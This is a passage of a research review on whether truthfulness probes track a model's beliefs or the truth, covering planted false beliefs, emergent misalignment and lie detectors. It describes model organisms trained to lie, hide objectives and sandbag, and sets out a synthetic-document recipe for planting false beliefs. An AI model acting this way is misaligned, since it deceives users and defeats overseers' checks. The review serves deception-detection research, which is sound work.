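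In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) give more evidence that error probes partly read the question. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. On full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Where only one model was right, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones. A probe that reads a particular model's beliefs should do better with that model's activations than with another's, and this seems a useful minimum test for any probe used on errors.

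### Wrong answers that the model endorses

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Lu took the truth from the answer key and used the model's own verdict as a stand-in for belief. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu then asked each model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and kept only answers for which the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The probe used activations at the last token of the answer, before this question appeared.

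The informative cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. In Lu's example of a wrong answer that is endorsed, the model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives that answer a 0.86 probability of being correct. A probe that reads truth should score the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, and one that reads belief should do the reverse.

A simplified version of Lu's model shows what decides the order. Let an activation be

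$$x = o\,u + s\,v$$

where $o$ is $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, $s$ is $+1$ if the model endorses the answer and $-1$ if not, and $u$ and $v$ are the directions for correctness and endorsement. Suppose that a researcher builds a probe by subtracting the average activation for rejected wrong answers from the average for endorsed right ones. The probe's direction is then $2u + 2v$. An endorsed wrong answer has the activation $v - u$, and a rejected right one has $u - v$. The difference between their scores is

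$$(2v - 2u)\cdot(2u + 2v) = 4\left(\lVert v \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2\right)$$

so the probe ranks endorsed errors higher whenever endorsement leaves a larger mark on the activations than correctness does. For statements on which the two agree, the probe works well either way.

Lu also built a probe from correctness labels alone, using the difference between the average activations of right and wrong answers. When trained on mathematics and tested on films, or the reverse, it tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected. The probability of this ordering was between 0.57 and 0.87 across the four models, where a probe that tracked truth perfectly would get 0 and one that tracked the model's verdicts perfectly would get 1. The probes therefore followed the model's verdicts more than the truth, even though they were trained only on correctness.

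Lu then separated the two directions. The correctness direction came from comparing right and wrong answers that had received the same verdict from the model, and the endorsement direction from comparing endorsed and rejected answers that were equally correct. Lu applied both, without further training, to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The endorsement direction predicted the model's verdicts better than chance in all 16 combinations of model, training subject and test set, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.82. The correctness direction predicted the truth worse than chance in all 16, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.49. The results on misconceptions therefore agree with those on films and mathematics, although this part of the experiment tested the separated directions and not an ordinary truth-labelled probe.

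For mathematics and films, Lu kept only questions that the model answered both rightly and wrongly within eight attempts, which leaves out questions it gets wrong every time. Lu also says that the endorsement signal might reflect commitment to an answer the model has just given, rather than an assessment of it. We can say that these probes read belief only if we assume that the model's "Yes" expresses one, and Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that self-reports in general do.

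*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result for a single model, Qwen2.5-7B. It trained a truthfulness probe on the first turn of a conversation and left the probe unchanged while the user replied. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction for accuracy was nearly orthogonal to the direction for the confidence a model expresses in words. Different ways of asking a model about its certainty may therefore draw on different internal signals.

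In Gekhman and colleagues' work, probes find right answers that the model doesn't give, but in Lu's they agree with the model's wrong verdicts. The two studies compare the probe with different things. Gekhman and colleagues mainly compare it with what the model produces, and in the Volvo example Gemma endorsed the right answer with a probability of 0.98 when asked. A probe that followed the model's verdicts would therefore seem to reveal hidden knowledge in their study and fail to track truth in Lu's. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gekhman and colleagues' probe also outperformed P(True).

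Researchers who want more misconceptions to test can't assume that a model believes the popular ones. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested language models on 50 myths, counting an answer of "True" as belief, and found that the models believed fewer of them than people did. If a probe marks such a myth as false, it may be correctly detecting that the model also thinks it is false, so researchers need to check first that the model believes the myth.

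### Questions without an answer key

Truth and belief differ least on the questions researchers use to test probes. A good model makes so few mistakes about settled facts that a probe tracking its beliefs perfectly would seldom disagree with one tracking the truth perfectly. If the same model is right about only 60% of open questions, the two probes would disagree on 40% of them, and nobody could tell which ones because nobody knows the answers.

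People mostly want a probe that reads a model's beliefs for questions whose answers they don't know, since they could otherwise check the model's statement directly. Settled questions that the model gets wrong are the closest substitute, yet common test designs remove them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, samples a model's answer to each question five times and calls a consistent answer its default belief, but discards every question on which that answer is false. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of testing whether probes can recover facts that a model contradicts while playing a role. But a test with such a filter can't distinguish a probe that reads truth from one that reads belief.

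Suppose a toxicologist asks a model whether a new compound is safe for the liver. The model answers that it is, but a probe trained on truth labels scores the answer as false. The model may believe that the compound is harmful and be hiding this, in which case she should stop relying on it. It may be guessing because the compound resembles nothing in its training data, in which case neither the answer nor the score is evidence about the liver. Or it may sincerely believe that the compound is safe while its activations contain some sign of the danger that the model doesn't use. In that case it hasn't lied, but she should still trust the probe over the answer. With a settled fact she could look up the answer and rule out some of these explanations, but for a new compound she has only the model's answer and the probe's score.

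## Does a probe follow a false belief that researchers have planted?

Natural mistakes are hard to use as test cases because researchers can rarely be sure that a model believes them and isn't guessing. They can partly avoid this problem by creating the mistake themselves. Suppose they train a model until it believes that the standard oven temperature for a cake is 450°F. Bakers use about 350°F, so the statement "The standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F" is still false, but the model now believes it. After the training, a probe that tracks belief should classify the statement as true, while a probe that tracks truth should still classify it as false. The researchers can also run the probe on the original model to check that the training caused the change.

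The test works only if the training changed the model's belief. A model can learn to repeat a false sentence about cakes without changing anything else it says about ovens. Researchers therefore need evidence, independent of the probe, that the model holds the planted belief.

### How to plant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of planting a claim, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They put a persuasive text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They used AlphaEdit, a method that rewrites the weights behind a single association, such as the one between cakes and 350°F. And they fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, which worked best. That method has three steps:

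1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model think of documents that would exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then write and revise them.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the model to predict the text, much as in its original training.

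Without the web pages and a marker that the researchers put at the start of each synthetic document, the model brings up the planted claim in unrelated conversations. The synthetic documents for one claim average about 500 tokens each and total about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate.

When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, it answered direct questions about the claim just as well but was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. So a model can give the planted answer when asked directly without holding the belief in any useful sense.

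The researchers planted 24 claims of four kinds. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had nothing to unlearn. Some were false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were blatantly false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

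### Testing whether the model holds the claim

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much a planted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested it partly by looking for the claim's effects in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the planted claim or the truth. The prompted models and those trained on documents often used the planted claims in these tasks, while the AlphaEdit models mostly didn't.

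The other tests pressed the model to abandon the false claim. In one, the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim. The models trained on documents mostly kept to it, except on some of the egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

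Models held some planted claims in one setting and dropped them in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when researchers showed it a text asserting the law and asked what was wrong. For a claim like that, it is unclear what a perfect belief probe should report. Claims that passed nearly all the tests are better for judging a probe, and prompted claims, which models acted on and then gave up, make a useful contrast.

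### What the probes read

Slocum and colleagues then trained logistic-regression probes on the altered model's activations, using 200 general-knowledge statements labeled true or false. For each question about a planted claim, they gave the probe two statements, one with the planted answer and one with the true answer. They counted the claim as believed only when the probe classified the planted statement as true and the true one as false.

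When the false claims were planted through documents, the probes mostly followed them, except for the most egregious ones. A probe that read the truth regardless of what the model believed would have labelled the planted claim false in every pair. So training a probe on truth labels doesn't always make it read the truth. The model presumably had the labelled facts right, and the probe apparently learned something that carried over to facts the model had wrong.

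However, the probes also classified most of the *prompted* claims as true, even though the models abandoned those claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues think the prompted models "know" that the claims are false. If so, the probe was wrong about the models' beliefs and may have been detecting what was true according to the conversation, an alternative explanation that Schouten and colleagues had tested with premises. Another possibility is that the prompt changed the models' beliefs and the challenge changed them back. The probe's readings would be the same in either case.

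A second experiment had a different result. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not planted. This time the probe's training data included planted claims, with the false ones labelled false. They trained on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. The probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

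This is what one would expect if truth labels reward a probe for contradicting the model. When the training data contained no planted claims, the probe followed the model's planted answers. When planted claims were included, the probe learned to score most of them as false, using something in the activations that distinguished them from other claims. That may not have been the model's doubt. When the researchers analysed one of these probes, they found that it partly responded to how ordinary a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do. A model could believe a claim completely while its activations still showed that it had learned the claim from unusual documents.

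### Is it belief, or only familiar text?

Planting a false claim separates a model's belief from the truth, but not from the probability the model assigns to the text. After training on tens of thousands of documents about baking cakes at 450°F, a probe that tracked only how likely the text was would also change its output.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took 12 recent events for which the model Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the real outcome, and taught it a false outcome for each in two ways. Both versions used the model's own answers to the same kinds of question, at similar length. To get the answers for the "instructed" version, they told the model to go along with the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the outcome had happened and told the model that it knew this to be true.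 They then deleted both sets of instructions and trained the model on the answers alone.

After training, every model asserted the false outcome. To measure belief, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truthfulness probe and calculated the margin

$$m = \frac{\bar r_{\text{true}} - \bar r_{\text{planted}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{planted}}$ are the probe's average scores for statements of the true and the planted outcome, and $\sigma$ is how much its scores vary on unrelated text. If the true statements average 3, the planted ones 1 and $\sigma$ is 2, the margin is 1, and the probe still favours the truth. After immersive training the margin was below zero for most events, so the probe favoured the planted outcome. Instructed training left more of the true outcome standing.

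A probe that tracked only truth would have favoured the true outcome every time. A probe that tracked how often a claim had appeared in the model's input would have given similar margins for the two versions, since both repeated the same claim in answer to the same kinds of question. The result therefore counts against both explanations. But the immersive answers also formed a more coherent story, so this experiment can't show whether the probe tracked belief or coherence.

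### Characters who believed false things

Researchers can also have a model play a character who held beliefs that we now know to be false. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether a model playing Darwin believes this too. The study's 15 characters were ten historical figures, including Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. The second set let them tell a change of belief from a general tendency to score false statements higher.

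They ran the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with several methods, three of which changed the model's weights:

- For persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. The questions included "Who are you?" and "Do you believe people can truly change?", so the training taught a character more than it taught particular claims.
- For character training, they wrote a short "constitution" for the character's voice and outlook and had a stronger model answer questions in accordance with it. They trained the model to prefer those answers to its own, then trained it further on descriptions of itself as the character.
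- Emergent misalignment involves no character from history. Researchers train a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, and it begins to give harmful answers about unrelated things. Before training, none of Llama's sampled answers to 24 open-ended questions were misaligned, and afterwards 6% were.

Raw probe scores are hard to compare between these models. Merely giving Llama a character in the system prompt lowered its scores for every kind of statement, including plain truths that have nothing to do with the character. The researchers therefore put each probe's scores on a common scale:

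$$z(s) = \frac{r(s) - \bar r_{\text{false}}}{\bar r_{\text{true}} - \bar r_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $r(s)$ is the probe's score for statement $s$, and the other two terms are its average scores for ordinary false and true statements. The rescaled value is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. If false statements average −4 and true ones 6, a claim that scores −1 has a value of 0.3. The "lift" is the claim's value after training minus its value before, so a lift of +0.05 means the claim moved a twentieth of the way from the false average to the true average.

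They also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests. They placed a false claim in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They recorded how often the model defended the claim. In a separate conversation, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim and recorded how often the model reasoned as if it were true. These are the results for Llama:

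| Training | Probe lift | Defended under challenge | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Qwen's lifts were in the same order, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

The researchers conclude that role-play is shallow, that emergent misalignment changes what a model represents as true, and that character training falls between the two. But the figures in the first column don't all measure the same thing. The +0.124 comes from layer 30 and is how far claims the character believed rose relative to claims it would have rejected. The other two are direct lifts. At layer 56, the layer used for emergent misalignment, the relative figure for character training was +0.201, and persona fine-tuning showed no such gain.

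The last row also mixes two sets of statements. The lift of +0.28 is an average over two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The 56% and 82% cover all 13 categories tested, which include simple facts about geography. The average lift over all 13 is only about +0.11.

### Two explanations for a probe that barely moves

A lift of +0.05 after persona fine-tuning could mean either that the model took on Darwin's voice without his beliefs, or that it took on his beliefs but the probe, which was trained on truth labels, still scored statements by whether they are true.

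The models' behaviour supports the first explanation in this case. The fine-tuned models defended claims at a rate of 14.2% when the character would have believed them, and 64.9% when the claims were true and the character would have accepted them. They often stayed in character while taking a claim back, so they hadn't simply dropped the role. This behaviour seems good evidence that the beliefs were weak. The probe adds little to it, since a probe that tracked truth would have given the same low figure.

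A better test of the probe is a case where behaviour strongly suggests a belief. After character training, Llama defended the character's false beliefs about as often as the persona-tuned models defended true statements, yet the probe's scores for those beliefs moved only an eighth to a fifth of the way towards true. Perhaps the model had partly adopted each belief, or had adopted a few completely and the rest not at all; an average can't distinguish the two. Or perhaps the probe was measuring a mixture of belief and truth, and so registered only some of the change.

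Emergent misalignment produces a sharper mismatch between probe and behaviour. On simple factual statements, the probe's output barely changed in Llama (a lift of +0.01), but the model defended falsehoods at high rates in all 13 categories, including this one. Across categories, the lift and the rate of defence were only loosely related. The correlation was about 0.47, which could easily be chance with 13 points. The researchers interpret the behaviour as a general rigidity, in which the model sticks to whatever it has apparently said. That is plausible, because the test presents the claim as something the model has already said. This also makes the 56% weak evidence of belief, and the agreement between the probe and the behaviour in the last row of the table less impressive than it looks.

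For persona fine-tuning, the two measures also agree at the level of single statements. Statements with a probe score one standard deviation below average were defended about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above it about 27%. The relationship held, though it was a little weaker, when the researchers used the change in each statement's score instead of the score itself, which helps rule out the explanation that some claims are simply more plausible than others. The correlation was small (0.21), but a probe that tracked only truth labels would show none, since all these statements are false.

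The researchers acknowledge that the probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood rather than belief, but they did rule out another explanation. They trained a second probe to separate claims the character would have believed from claims the character would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe wasn't simply picking out what Darwin would say. Some of the effect may still come from the format of the conversation. On Llama, a control that put 32 unrelated encyclopaedia facts before the statements produced more than a third of the relative gain from 32 facts about the character's life.

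### Retraining the probe

Training can also change how a model represents truth, so that a probe fitted to the original model no longer points in the right direction. Researchers usually measure this change by the cosine of the angle between the old direction and a new one fitted to the altered model. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. After emergent misalignment, the cosine was 0.58 in Llama, an angle of about 55 degrees, and 0.49 in Qwen 3 8B. It averaged 0.40 after character training. After persona fine-tuning, it was 0.97 at layer 30 and 0.82 for the comparison with character training.

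A probe frozen along its old direction therefore misses part of any change. If a claim's activation moves one unit along the new direction, a frozen probe whose cosine with that direction is 0.58 registers only 0.58 of a unit. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* therefore uses a retrained probe for every model whose weights changed. But retraining uses the truth labels again, which penalize the probe for reading any false beliefs that the altered model has acquired about the training statements.

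The effect of retraining a probe depends on its training statements. If they are about cities and translations and the planted belief is about the aether, the labels probably still match what the model believes, and retraining should do little harm. If the planted claims are among the training statements, as in Slocum and colleagues' second experiment, retraining can reverse the probe's verdict. Dies and colleagues had already shown that changing a probe's training labels can change its verdicts even when the model stays the same.

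The choice of probe also changes the size of the result:

| | Retrained probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Llama, denial of atrocities | +0.29 | +0.48 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen 3 8B, denial of atrocities | +0.16 | +0.52 |
| Character training, Llama, relative gain | +0.201 | +0.04 |
| Character training, Qwen 3 8B, relative gain | +0.089 | +0.05 |

For emergent misalignment, the frozen probe shows a bigger change, so the rotation can't have created the result. For character training on Llama, it shows almost no change. When the researchers kept the old direction but recalculated the scale's 0 and 1 on the altered model, the gain for character training rose to +0.39. The estimated change for the same models and statements therefore ranges from 0.04 to 0.39. All the estimates have the same sign, which gives some confidence in the direction of the change, but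 the ranking of the methods in the first table depends partly on which probe one trusts.

One solution is a readout that uses no truth labels. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a "Jacobian lens", which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would push the model towards saying. While the model wrote about a claim, they measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false claim in the prompt made these words appear far more strongly than usual. In a model trained on synthetic documents about a claim, that claim did not have this effect, although other false claims still did. This is how a belief reader should behave.

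But the lens is fixed too, because Sutradhar and Roger fitted it to the original model. If training changes the direction in which the model represents falsity, the words will stop appearing even if the model's beliefs haven't changed. Training on synthetic documents also seems to have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained this way on a single claim became worse at telling real things, such as places, from invented ones. A probe's reading might then change because the model has become worse at this distinction rather than because it has adopted the planted claim.

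### Does emergent misalignment change what a model believes?

Emergent misalignment produced the largest lifts in the role-play study, and its researchers suggest that emergent misalignment reshapes the model's worldview. There is good evidence of some change. The lift grew with the amount of harmful training, from +0.21 with 4,000 examples to +0.28 with about 7,000. It reached +0.51 in a model that was trained on three harmful datasets and gave misaligned answers 38% of the time. The lift also appeared in a model trained on insecure code. On Llama, a character model trained with the same recipe on the same number of examples had a smaller lift than the misaligned model.

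As a test of a probe, though, this case differs from a planted belief, because the training data was about medicine and the scores rose on statements about history. The researchers know what they trained the model on, but they have to infer from its behaviour what it came to believe about the Holocaust. Many of the statements also aren't purely factual. Labelling "Adolf Hitler was a visionary leader" false is partly a moral judgement, and a higher score might reflect a change in the model's values, or in the character it was playing, more than a change in its beliefs about what happened.

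Experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues link misalignment to *disbelief*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school maths problems, sorted into five grades of wrongness. After training on the mildest errors, which the model found easiest to accept, about 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most extreme errors. Likewise, for the 12 planted events, the more strongly the probe still favoured the true outcome after instructed training, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Immersive training, which left the model believing more of what it said, produced less misalignment than instructed training for 11 of the 12 events.

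These results don't contradict the role-play study, since a model might disbelieve what it was trained to say about medicine or maths and still change its mind about history. But they offer another explanation for a misaligned model's behaviour. Training a model to assert things it believes are false might teach it to act like a speaker who knowingly says false things, and such a speaker would also defend a false claim when challenged. Consistent with this, models trained on wrong answers scored higher for dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness on separate measures of character.

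The maths models also show how a probe can err by tracking what a model says, rather than by tracking the truth. After training, the models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still gave the right answer a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. The truthfulness probe had become less able to tell the wrong answers from the right ones, and the effect was stronger when the training answers were wilder. If the multiple-choice probabilities reflect the model's belief, the probe had shifted towards what the model had learned to say, but if the probe was right, the model had partly come to believe its wrong answers and the multiple-choice test missed the change.

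## How can a lie be told from an honest mistake?

People who want to read a model's beliefs often want to catch it lying. A lie is an assertion the speaker believes to be false, so whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's belief, not on the facts. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested several lie detectors on language models. They instructed one detector, itself a language model, to count a true statement as a lie if the speaker thinks it false, and not to count a false statement that the speaker believes.

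This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, give the example of a model that answers "Toronto" when someone asks it for an incorrect capital of France. By this definition the model has lied, although it probably didn't mean to mislead anyone.

Suppose someone asks a model whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. There are four possibilities:

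| | The model says what it believes | The model contradicts its belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Its belief is right** | "Canberra", a true and sincere answer | "Sydney", a lie |
| **Its belief is wrong** | "Sydney", an honest mistake | "Canberra", a lie that happens to be true |

A lie detector built on a truth probe would flag both "Sydney" answers, including the honest mistake, and pass both "Canberra" answers, including the lie. A detector built on a belief probe would flag the two lies, which are in the right-hand column. Neither would catch all deception, because a model can also mislead with true statements. Truth probes flagged such statements less often than lies in most of the tests in Berger (2026), *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

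### How many of the flagged statements would be lies?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions like the one about Australia. It believes the right answer to 900 of them and lies 5% of the time, whether or not its belief is right. It therefore tells 50 lies, of which 45 are false and 5 happen to be true, and makes 95 honest mistakes. A perfect truth reader would flag all 140 false statements, but only 45 of them are lies.

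Its balanced accuracy would still look good. It catches 45 of the 50 lies and clears 855 of the 950 honest statements, which is 90% in both cases. In general, if the model's belief is right on a share $b$ of the questions and it lies at a rate $\ell$, the truth reader's balanced accuracy as a lie detector is $b$, whatever the value of $\ell$. But the share of flagged statements that are lies is

$$\frac{\ell b}{\ell b + (1-\ell)(1-b)}$$

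With $b = 0.9$ and $\ell = 0.05$ this is 32%. On hard questions, where the model might be right only 60% of the time, it falls to 7%.

Fewer lies turn out to be true by luck when questions have more than two possible answers. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and wants to mislead might say "Melbourne", which is also false, so the truth reader would flag it. But honest mistakes remain, and they cause most of the false alarms.

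Someone who only wants correct answers might be happy to hear about mistakes as well as lies. But a lie about Australia is a reason to doubt what the model says about everything else, while a mistake just calls for a correction.

The usual tests wouldn't reveal this problem, because they leave out the bottom row of the table. Cooney and colleagues built Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. After that filter, every lie is false and every honest answer is true, so a probe that detects only truth would get a perfect score.

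Something like this seems to have happened in one of Wang and colleagues' tests. They collected multiple-choice questions that a Claude model answered correctly when the wording was neutral, but incorrectly when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful. In Claude Haiku 3.5 they found an internal feature for "correct multiple-choice answer". A lie detector built on that feature was right every time, which would happen whether the feature tracks truth or belief.

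### Labelling a lie requires knowing the belief

To test a lie detector on honest mistakes as well as lies, researchers first have to sort the statements into the two groups. To do that, they need to know what the model believed when it made each statement, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. Cooney and colleagues point out that this makes the test circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can include only lies that they can already detect in some other way. The test would leave out the most worrying kind of lie, one that a model kept up in every setting.

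In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda say that a detector should look for known falsehoods, where the model believes one thing and says another, rather than absolute falsehoods, which are false whatever the model believes. A model asked about an event after its training data ends may be wrong, and nothing inside it would show that its answer was false.

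The usual way to find out what a model believes is to ask it in a neutral setting and assume that it holds the same belief in the setting where it says something different. To show that this can fail, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Since Gemini normally says that it is Gemini, "I am Qwen" would count as a lie under the usual method. But Gemini still said it was Qwen when they told it that it could stop role-playing, and it gave up the claim only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or under prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt said "*Pretend* you are Qwen", telling it to stop role-playing was enough to make it drop the claim. They conclude that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed, so its claim was closer to an honest mistake. The comparison is good evidence that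 the two prompts work differently, but weaker evidence that Gemini's belief changed, because a determined liar would also keep repeating the claim.

A false statement can also be part of a fiction. In one item from MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked the model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model takes the scene as fiction, it isn't lying when it says something false, just as an actor isn't lying when speaking a false line.

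The answer key itself can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined an earlier test that used the same harmful-wording method as Wang and colleagues, with questions from a set about dangerous knowledge. They had a model without refusal training check that set, and it objected to nearly a third of the questions, mostly because it marked the official answer as wrong. It disagreed with 34% of the labels on answers marked as lies and 13% of those on answers marked as honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but Cooney and colleagues found a similar error rate when they checked some of the questions by hand.

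### Models that learn to say false things

Researchers can try to get around these problems by training a model to lie about something specific. A model trained to have a known trait, so that people can test their methods on it, is called a model organism. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue and be lying, or it might have come to believe that the sky is green and be mistaken. It might also have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no sense that it is asserting anything false. A truth reader would flag "The sky is green" in all three cases.

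A wrong answer is most likely to be a reflex when training has tied wrong answers to a cue. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers if the user's name was Alice. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that such a model is trying to get Alice to believe anything. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, and continued whining at an obviously sceptical owner would support this explanation. They also suggest that a model trained on a cue might come to believe that the cue changes which answer is right.

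Wang and colleagues looked for evidence on this in a similar model. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do maths problems as badly as a weaker model unless a password was present. With the password absent, they then showed it transcripts of its own solutions and asked whether they contained false statements. Its answers distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. When they let the model write the next part of a conversation, it acknowledged an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but it also claimed to have made one after 40% of its correct solutions. Wang and colleagues call their evidence significant but not definitive.

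Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights and asked how their makers had checked that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about:

| Family | What the model does | Evidence that it holds the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Performs badly unless a password is present | Only the behaviour itself |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Same, with other odd behaviours as distractions | Only the behaviour itself |
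| AuditBench | Has one of 14 hidden habits and resists confessing | Only the behaviour itself |
| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word but never says it | The word was never in its training data |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction but denies it can read it | The decoded instruction was never in its training data |
| Soft-Trigger | Performs badly when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | The test phrases were never in its training data |
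| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender but denies knowing it | Makes the same assumption on new questions where gender matters indirectly |

The makers of the second family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). The evidence for the middle three is better, but a model could still have learned a general pattern linking inputs to outputs. The evidence is best for Gender Secret, but when Cooney and colleagues put new questions to the original model that supposedly believed the user was female, it treated the user as male 23% of the time.

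Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Before any special training, it answered yes when Cooney and colleagues asked whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about four hidden habits it didn't have, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. These are presumably honest mistakes. If a model can be sincerely wrong about its own goals, a researcher can't assume that a false denial is a lie.

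### Checking the belief in the model's reasoning

To get better test cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Of the seven types, two assumed a user's gender, four had habits such as inventing citations, and one deliberately failed maths questions asked in English.

They made each organism by writing a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and told the model to mention it in its reasoning but deny it in its answer. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model make small corrections, and then trained the original model on the responses without the system prompt. When someone asks the "female" model whether it thinks the user is male or female, it mentions in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then answers that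 it has no information about the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they threw out any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the organisms had learned to write such reasoning, so it could have been just another reflex. The second check therefore tested two of the three groups on new questions that involved the belief only indirectly. One question asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", where the past participle can show the speaker's gender. The gender organisms made the intended assumption on 60% of such questions when built on Qwen 3.5 and on 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The third group, the organisms with other habits, didn't get the second check.

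They compared these organisms with 31 ordinary models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, that lied on instruction in Varied Deception. They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, named after the organisation whose researchers developed it in 2025, is a classifier trained on the activations of models told to be honest or deceptive. Its training statements stop five words before the end, so they usually lack the part that would make them true or false.
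- The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activations as the model answers that question about its previous message.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the statement, and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- The judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning but not the system prompt.

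When the models lied on instruction, all four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On the models trained to lie, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lying on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, lying on instruction | AUROC, trained to lie |
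|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
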